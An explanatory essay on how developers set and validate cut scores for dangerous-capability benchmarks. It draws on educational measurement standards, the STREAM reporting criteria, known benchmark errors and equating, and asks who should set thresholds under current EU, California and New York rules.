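A developer measures every safety margin from a cut score, so even a wide margin gives little protection if the cut is in the wrong place. There is no correct cut to compare it with, so people have to check the reasoning and evidence behind it. The measurement specialist Michael Kane, writing about law exams in The Bar Examiner (2002), treats a pass mark as valid to the extent that evidence supports it for its purpose, including evidence from people who have seriously tried to find fault with it.

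Kane separates the description of the required competence from the score that represents it. For AI, these are the capability threshold and the cut score. People may agree that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, but disagree about how far. Kane considers this a smaller problem than an unclear description, which leaves no basis for even an approximate score. A company that hasn't decided what counts as "significant" help to a novice would therefore gain more from deciding that than from adding 200 virology questions.

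He finds a standard easiest to defend when it reflects a definite requirement of the work and falling short creates a specific risk. US courts mostly rejected minimum heights and weights for police and firefighters because employers hadn't shown that these affected the job. But employers could defend a minimum height for pilots, who have to see out of the cockpit and reach the controls. OpenAI set three of its biology thresholds for Astra at roughly the level of the 80th-percentile expert. Those thresholds have the same weakness as the firefighters' minimum height until somebody shows that advice at that level changes what a novice can do.

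### Procedural, internal and external evidence

*Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy* (2017) credits Kane with dividing the evidence for a cut score into procedural, internal and external types. Cizek and colleagues list criteria under the same headings.

Procedural evidence covers how the organisers chose and trained the judges, and whether they defined the standard clearly, followed their plan and kept records. Cizek and colleagues recommend surveying the judges twice, after training to check that they understand the task and at the end to ask whether they trust the result. For an AI benchmark, this evidence would show who set the cut, why the developer chose those people, and whether they all understood what they were estimating. A short survey after training might have shown that some of the OECD's experts were picturing one general system and others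 a set of narrow ones.

A good procedure doesn't guarantee that the threshold is right. Andrew and Hecht's judges used two established methods on the same exam and arrived at passing scores of 46% and 69%.

Internal evidence shows whether the result is stable. Another panel should set about the same cut, and each judge's estimates should roughly match the actual difficulty of the questions. Test-takers should usually get the same verdict if they retake the test. For a benchmark, this means a model should usually fall on the same side of the cut when given a fresh set of similar questions.

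Suppose the threshold is 60% and each version of the test has 100 independent questions. A model that would average 45% over many versions would get the same verdict on two of them more than 99% of the time, compared with about 77% for a model that would average 54%. A developer that reports only one score of 54% and the verdict "below" leaves out how likely another version is to give the same verdict.

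External evidence comes from outside the standard-setting exercise. Cizek and colleagues give the example of a state reading test that rates 72% of pupils as proficient when a national test with similar content rates 39% of the same age group that way, which makes at least one of the two cuts suspect. They also warn that agreement between two methods shows only precision, because both could be wrong in the same way.

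External evidence for a dangerous-capability threshold shows whether models above the cut give people more help in causing harm than models below it do. This evidence is the most important kind and the hardest to get. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some, because novices rarely completed the core tasks even with a model that had outscored most virologists.

### What the testing profession requires

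Three American professional associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee that will revise it. The *Standards* were written for tests of people, but most of their requirements for cut scores would make equal sense for AI.

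According to "Validity", the first chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, it is wrong to speak of "the validity of the test" without naming a use. Anyone who uses a score in a new way has to justify that use and collect new evidence if necessary. A benchmark that ranks models well may therefore be unsuitable for deciding which ones a company can release.

When a claim depends on expert judges, the chapter requires the organisers to report fully how they selected the judges, and the judges' qualifications, training and instructions. They must also report how far the judges agreed, whether they decided independently and, if not, how they may have influenced each other. Judges may work towards a consensus, but nobody should then treat their answers as statistically independent. This rules out quoting the 0.05-point standard error from the last round of Li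 and Wu's panel as if 12 teachers had independently chosen almost the same cut score.

Testers who claim that a certain score predicts a certain level of performance elsewhere should also report the performance that goes with each score, because a correlation isn't enough. Suppose five models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% on a biology test, and novices using them succeed at a laboratory task 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4% of the time. The correlation is perfect, but the strongest model is barely more helpful than the weakest, so these results give no reason to put a threshold between them.

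*The future is here* (Doğan, 2016) quotes two further rules from the 2014 edition. Testers should report the standard error of measurement near each cut score and estimate what percentage of test-takers would get the same classification twice. Cizek and colleagues quote a rule from the 1999 edition that the cut score for a professional licence should depend on the skills the job needs, and that nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against choosing a cut score because the next model will fall below it.

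The *Validity* chapter says that higher stakes may call for more evidence, while expensive data may justify less. Tests for weapons knowledge have very high stakes and very expensive data, so developers and their critics can both cite the chapter. The cost of a laboratory trial is a fair reason not to run one on every model, but not a good reason never to check the threshold that the developer applies to all of them.

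### What STREAM asks developers to report

Outsiders can't assess this evidence unless the developer publishes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its creators revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

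A report gets partial credit on thresholds for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would show either, briefly justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. Other criteria cover what results would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results.

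Anthropic's 2025 system card gave the 50% and 80% thresholds for its long virology tasks but not where they came from, so it would probably get only partial credit for them.

STREAM includes sample passages that show developers what good reporting looks like. In one, an imaginary developer has registered with an outside party, before testing, that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates average 60% on this imaginary test, and its multiple-choice questions are easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of the capability and would lead to more testing. The developer acknowledges that about 30% of the questions cover techniques most attackers wouldn't need.

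The Delphi panel of eight experts in another sample passage is also an illustration, so it can't be cited as a study or used as a source of numbers. A real panel of eight would be rather small.

The scheme rates only how a test is reported. Its creators point out that a report could meet every criterion and still describe a badly flawed test, as long as readers had enough information to notice the flaws. Developers can withhold dangerous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it received them. This is a reasonable compromise for the test questions, but the cut score and the date the developer chose it would rarely be dangerous to publish.

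### Whether a threshold may change

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, so that they don't have to debate it once the results are in. They expect disagreements at the design stage too, but consider them far less of a problem. STREAM also calls for developers to define thresholds beforehand, because this promotes impartiality.

Even honest staff can bias a result if they review the test questions after seeing the score. Suppose a model that scores above 60% can't be deployed, and two weeks before launch a model gets 62 of 100 questions right. Staff look through the test and find six ambiguous questions, all of which the model got right. Without them, the score is 56 out of 94, or 59.6%, which is below the cut. Each objection may be correct. But if the model had scored 58%, probably nobody would have looked for ambiguous questions, including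 ones it got wrong, whose removal would have raised the score.

People who want to be able to revise thresholds also have a good case. The *Validity* chapter describes validation as never completely finished, because new information can always change what a score means. Kane gives the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1998 lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25. The change reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. The agency made it because evidence linked illness to weights below the old cutoff, and keeping that cutoff for consistency would have meant ignoring the evidence.

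The two sides are partly talking about different changes. Correcting a faulty question shouldn't change the capability threshold, although it may well move the cut score that represents it. New evidence about what novices can do might change the threshold itself, and then whoever is responsible for it should announce a policy change rather than present it as a technical correction.

A developer can allow both kinds of change and still limit the temptation. People who haven't seen the model's answers can decide which questions to remove. The developer can publish the result under both the old and new cuts. It could also apply a stricter cut immediately but a looser one only from the next model. That last rule would sometimes keep a harmless model restricted for a few extra months, which seems acceptable when missing a dangerous model is much worse.

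### When the questions are wrong

Faulty benchmarks are common enough that developers should plan for them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the answer key to a biology test were wrong for 42 of its 100 questions, a model that could truly answer 60% of them would score about 35% (60% of the other 58) and look safe against a threshold of 50%. This is an extreme case, because many errors are ambiguities or typing mistakes that don't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

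OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found errors of that more serious kind. The benchmark has 500 real software problems, and a program marks each solution by running tests on it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every solution, even a perfect model would score 84% and miss a rule-in threshold of 85%.

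OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. Since the other fault lowers scores, a developer can't correct for both by adding a fixed number of points. OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, so it probably missed tests that wrongly accept bad solutions, which would mostly be among the problems that models passed. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

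A correction that only removes bad questions can still move the cut. Suppose an Angoff panel estimates the borderline candidate's chances of answering ten questions correctly as 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 6, so the cut is 60%. If the two hardest questions turn out to be faulty, the chances for the other eight add up to 5.6, and the cut rises to 70%. If the two easiest are faulty instead, the cut falls to 52.5%, and a developer that kept it at 60% would clear models scoring between 52.5% and 60% for deployment, although the panel's estimates put them above the standard.

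If there was no panel, the developer can *equate* the two versions by finding the score on the new version that requires as much ability as the old cut did on the old version. Exam boards do this so that candidates aren't penalized for getting a harder paper. Repeating this after a correction is called re-equating.

Suppose every question on the old version had a difficulty of 0, and the cut was 60%. In the one-parameter model, that cut corresponds to an ability of about 0.41. The developer keeps half of the questions and replaces the rest. Models that answer both halves score lower on the new questions, whose estimated difficulty is 1. A model at the old standard would get 60% of the old questions right but only 36% of the new ones, so the equated cut is 48%.

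Equating works only if the unchanged questions are still as hard as they were. If they have leaked into training data, newer models will score too high on them, the replacements will look harder than they are, and the equated cut score will be too low. A developer that based its cut score on a human baseline should also re-mark the experts' answers with the corrected key, since errors in the old key may have lowered their scores.

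A change of format needs the same care. STREAM mentions that OpenAI converted a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55% on a test with four options per question, but about 40% on an open-ended version. The threshold for the same level of knowledge is therefore about 15 points lower on the open-ended version.

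Equating preserves the old standard, including any mistake in it. If the old cut of 60% was too high to catch a dangerous model, the equated cut of 48% is too high as well.

### Who should set it

In education, the panel only recommends a cut score, and a body such as a state board of education or a medical board decides. Cizek and colleagues advise having a separate committee write the descriptions of each level beforehand, for policymakers to approve. The descriptions, the recommended score and the final decision come from different groups, and the candidates control none of them. An AI developer, by contrast, often writes the description, picks the test, sets the cut score and decides whether to release the model.

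Developers know their models best, can test versions without safeguards, and can respond quickly when a test turns out to be faulty. But they lose money when a model fails a test. STREAM cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. Even an honest developer could set a bad threshold because it found the arguments for a higher one more persuasive.

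An outside evaluator has less reason to favour a particular result, although it may depend on the developer for access and payment. A regulator has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, since that is a question of values, but may lack the expertise to judge 300 virology questions. It would make sense for government to decide what ability or risk is intolerable, an independent panel to turn that into a cut score, and the developer to run the test under outside supervision.

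Current rules leave developers to decide most of what evidence a threshold needs. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to define their own measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, or to justify other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't reached, and companies must leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

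California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they use outside assessors. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Companies can therefore revise their thresholds, and others can criticize the revisions, but the reasons might appear only after the company has used the new threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

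None of these rules sets a cut score or requires a company to show that another panel would have chosen the same one. Regulators could ask for much better evidence without choosing any numbers themselves. They could require each company to disclose who set the cut score, what each judge proposed before any discussion, when the company fixed the final score, and what evidence from outside the benchmark supports it.
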